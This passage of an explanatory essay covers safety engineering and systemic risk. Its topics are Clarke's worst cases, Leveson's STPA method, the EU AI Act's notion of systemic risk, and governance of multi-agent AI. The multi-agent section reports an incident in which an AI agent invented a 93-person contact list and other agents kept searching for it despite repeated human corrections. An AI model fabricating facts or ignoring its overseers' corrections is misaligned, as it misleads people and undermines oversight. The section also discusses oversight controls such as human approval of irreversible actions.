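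Oil companies also had a plan for a large spill in Alaska's Prince William Sound. It assumed that crews would recover much of the oil, although nobody had ever done so after a large spill in open water. When the Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989, the barge that should have carried the clean-up equipment had been unloaded and was awaiting repairs.

A plan like this may be worse than no plan if it persuades people to accept a hazard they would otherwise have rejected. Drills can show whether a plan works, but they cost far more than writing the plan, and a company that expects to fail a drill has little reason to hold one.

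In *Worst Cases* (2006), Clarke argues that people should reason from what is possible as well as from what is probable. An engineer may estimate that a reactor's containment building has a tiny chance of failing. Clarke would also ask what would happen to the people downwind if it did fail, and whether the roads could handle evacuating them all. People can answer these questions even if the engineer's estimate is wrong.

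Almost anything is possible, including a disaster caused by the precautions. Clarke does not want to abandon probability, but he gives planners no firm rule for deciding which possibilities to spend money on. They can shorten the list by starting from losses instead of causes. For example, a hospital can work out how it would manage for three days without power even if it has not listed every way the supply could fail. It would then be better prepared for a power failure with an unforeseen cause, but not for a kind of loss that nobody had considered.

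### Leveson's method in four steps

Nancy Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), also starts from losses. It treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines give commands and receive information about the results, and they can give a dangerous command even when nothing has broken. Leveson and John Thomas describe the method in the *STPA Handbook* (2018).

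In a public swimming pool, for example, a large pump circulates the water through a pipe. A controller uses readings from a sensor in the pipe to switch two small pumps on and off. One adds bleach, which kills germs, and the other adds acid, which keeps the bleach effective.

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is that swimmers fall ill or get hurt. The hazards are infected water and poisonous water or gas. Bleach and acid give off chlorine gas if they mix before the pool water dilutes them.
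2. **Draw the control structure.** The analysts draw who commands what, and what information comes back. An attendant switches the large pump on and off, and the controller commands the small pumps. The drawing shows that nothing tells the controller whether the water is flowing.
3. **Look for unsafe commands.** The analysts examine each command in four ways. For the command to add bleach and acid, they might write:

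| How the command could be unsafe | What happens |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Germs multiply |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | The water is not flowing, so the chemicals mix undiluted |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Dosing starts before the flow has returned |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The water has too little or too much bleach |

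4. **Work out how it could happen.** The attendant stops the large pump to clean a filter. The still water around the sensor does not change, so the controller goes on adding bleach and acid. Chlorine gas collects in the pipe, and when the attendant restarts the pump, it pushes the gas into the pool.

Accidents like this have injured swimmers at real pools. A switch that stops the dosing whenever the water stops flowing would break the link. The switch can fail too, so the analysts should add it to the drawing and go through the steps again.

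STPA can find interactions that occur through commands and information, even when no part has failed. It could probably have exposed the fault in the Mars Polar Lander. Analysts who asked what would happen if a confirmation reached a driverless taxi too late might also have anticipated the traffic jams in San Francisco.

The method is less likely to reveal a connection that nobody draws, such as the path the oil took along the shaft of the *Dauntless Colocotronis*. It also cannot find a physical effect unknown to science. If no chemist had known how bleach and acid react, the analysts would have had no reason to worry about the pipe. The drawing also goes out of date as people change their routines.

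*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) reports that analysts using STPA found so many ways for a US missile defence system to launch by accident that its deployment was delayed by six months. This suggests that earlier analyses had missed many of them, but it doesn't show how many the STPA analysts missed. Designers can use the results to reduce the system's complexity, and to loosen its coupling if the analysis shows that a command leaves people too little time.

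### Following a cascade

An STPA drawing needs a boundary, which is hard to choose when one network depends on another. Schweizer and Juhola (2024), in *Navigating systemic risks*, stress that analysts choose a system's boundaries and may hide important assumptions in that choice. They consider risk governance a success in fields such as food and workplace safety. But it struggles with systemic risk, the possible breakdown of a whole system that society relies on, partly because it still divides problems into compartments.

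*Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* (Logan, Rachunok and colleagues, 2026) sorts assessment methods by how far they can trace a disaster's effects. The simplest might add up the cost of the bridges a tsunami destroys. A more capable method also counts the patients who can no longer reach an undamaged hospital.

The most capable assessment methods include feedback. Suppose one of the bridges carried a power line to the depots that store building materials. If that bridge failed, the depots would lose electricity and could not supply the repair crews, so the bridges would stay closed for longer and the hospital would stay cut off. According to Logan and colleagues, most assessments used in practice cannot account for such a loop.

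They call for research on tracing consequences, representing uncertainty, comparing trade-offs, working out causes, making assumptions open to challenge and presenting results. The work on causes matters because a remedy can backfire. A model may show that a stronger levee reduces flooding, but the levee may also encourage building on the land behind it, which puts more people in danger if it fails.

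When nobody can give reliable odds, Logan and colleagues recommend plans that work in many possible futures and that people can change later. For example, a town might choose between three sea walls. In this invented case, a low wall costs $10 million but allows $50 million of flood damage if the sea rises a lot:

| Total cost in millions | Sea rises a little | Sea rises a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | $10 | $60 |
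| High wall | $18 | $18 |
| Low wall on foundations that can carry a higher one | $12 | $20 |

The adaptable wall is not the cheapest option in either outcome, but it costs at most $2 million more than the cheapest. The town can choose it without knowing how likely each outcome is, though it still has to know that the danger comes from the sea.

Assessment can show engineers where to loosen coupling, for instance by moving the power line off the bridge, but assessment alone does not loosen it. Logan and colleagues offer a research agenda, not a tested remedy. Schweizer, a co-author of the agenda, and Juhola note that few studies have measured whether any form of governance works, and even fewer have done so for systemic risks.

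### What the EU calls systemic

The EU's AI Act gives "systemic risk" a narrower meaning. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, divide its definition into parts. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to, for example, health, safety or fundamental rights. It must be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on these models.

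The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This test applies to one model at a time. If six companies ran purchasing agents on small models, each trained with a tenth of that amount, the agents might create a shortage by reacting to one another's orders, yet none of the models would trigger the presumption. The European Commission can also designate models on other grounds, but it would still be assessing individual models rather than the links between them.

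Hacker and colleagues object that this definition contradicts decades of research on finance, where systemic risk comes from interaction and not from the properties of a single bank. They also point out that a model could lose its systemic status when a better one appears, even if just as many people still rely on the older model. Hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, also fit the definition badly, because they tend to become rarer as models improve and so are hardly specific to the most advanced ones.

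They would remove the market condition and separate the definition of systemic risk from the rules that decide which companies have extra duties, which would be clearer than the present law. A government may have good reasons to exempt small firms from those duties, but their models could still cause harm.

However, their own definition is very broad. It covers several models failing together, which would include groups of agents, but they also apply it to discrimination, hallucinations and AI's energy use. A biased model can harm millions of people separately without any failure passing from one system to another. Beck's account of harm from normal industry describes this better than Perrow's, and the remedy is to correct the model rather than loosen its links to other systems. Similarly, the Act's present duties may make a model less dangerous or limit the damage it does, but they do little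 about the coupling between the systems that use it.

### Controls for groups of agents

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) deal with those links directly. They wrote the report for Australia's industry department, which has not committed to any of the report's recommendations. They mainly argue that the available controls depend on who governs the agents. A company that runs all the agents can stop the whole group. If several companies run them, the companies can agree on common rules, but each can stop only its own agents. On the open internet nobody is in charge, so a company should treat unknown agents as untrustworthy.

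In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while taking part in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with its name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

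A label showing who had created the file, and on what evidence, might have exposed the mistake. Using models from different companies had not prevented it. Reid and colleagues still recommend using a variety of models. They cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

Other controls correspond closely to Perrow's concepts. In one example, an assistant asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney without naming the departure airport, and the booking agent guesses wrong. If the agents have to use a form with required fields, the booking can't proceed until someone enters the departure airport. This reduces complexity by removing many of the ways one agent can misread another.

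Requiring a person to approve irreversible actions loosens the coupling, but only if that person has time to think. If a reviewer can properly check 30 actions an hour and the agents propose 300, the company must hire nine more reviewers, slow the agents down or let most actions through unchecked. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload beforehand and pausing less important agents when reviewers reach it. Capping how long agents can run and how many copies they can make only limits the damage.

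Some of the controls create new connections. Agents from many companies may come to depend on one identity register or one collection of tools, which can then become a common cause of failure. Reid and colleagues describe how an attacker who altered a shared tool could reach agents at dozens of organisations within hours. They recommend digital signatures that let an agent check where a tool came from, but the agents then depend on the signing system too.

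Companies usually approve a new system after listing everything it will do, but no one can write such a list for a general-purpose agent, which means it can't be fully assessed before approval. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent to a few tasks, which reduces complexity but also makes it less useful.

Reid and colleagues suggest that a company could instead approve each of the agent's plans, or give it more freedom as it builds a good record, the way it would with an apprentice. They add that nobody can hold an AI accountable the way they could an apprentice. A good record also provides little evidence about rare interactions.

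### Who answers for a city's agents?

In a city, the agents may belong to separate public authorities. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *Governing What the EU AI Act Excludes*, imagine one system changing the traffic signals on a road while another cuts the electricity there. Each system may follow its own rules, but a resident harmed by the combination has no single authority to hold to account.

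The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI, but not when the AI serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. European data protection law fills part of the gap, but the authority that receives a complaint may have no access to the records of the other system involved. Beck's concept of organised irresponsibility fits this case well, because no office can explain the result even though each can explain its own decision.

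The EU has since postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Butt and colleagues had already argued that a delay would not close the gap, because the gap comes from the exclusion, not the timetable.

The proposed AgentGov-SC scheme contains 25 measures, which cover individual agents, coordination between agents and the city as a whole. The measures become stricter as the agents gain autonomy. Most concern oversight and accountability, which can help people find out what happened and obtain a remedy. A clear rule about who may pause another authority's agent could also loosen the coupling, if that person can act before the next agent does.

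So far, Butt and colleagues have tried the scheme only on paper. They traced a chain of failures through three smart-city systems in the United Arab Emirates and compared it with a simpler scenario involving one system. A paper exercise can show which measures would apply, but not whether staff would carry them out in time or notice an interaction missing from the scenario. Clarke's warning about untested plans therefore applies to this scheme. A city could learn more from a drill in which the traffic and electricity authorities had to find and stop each other's agents.
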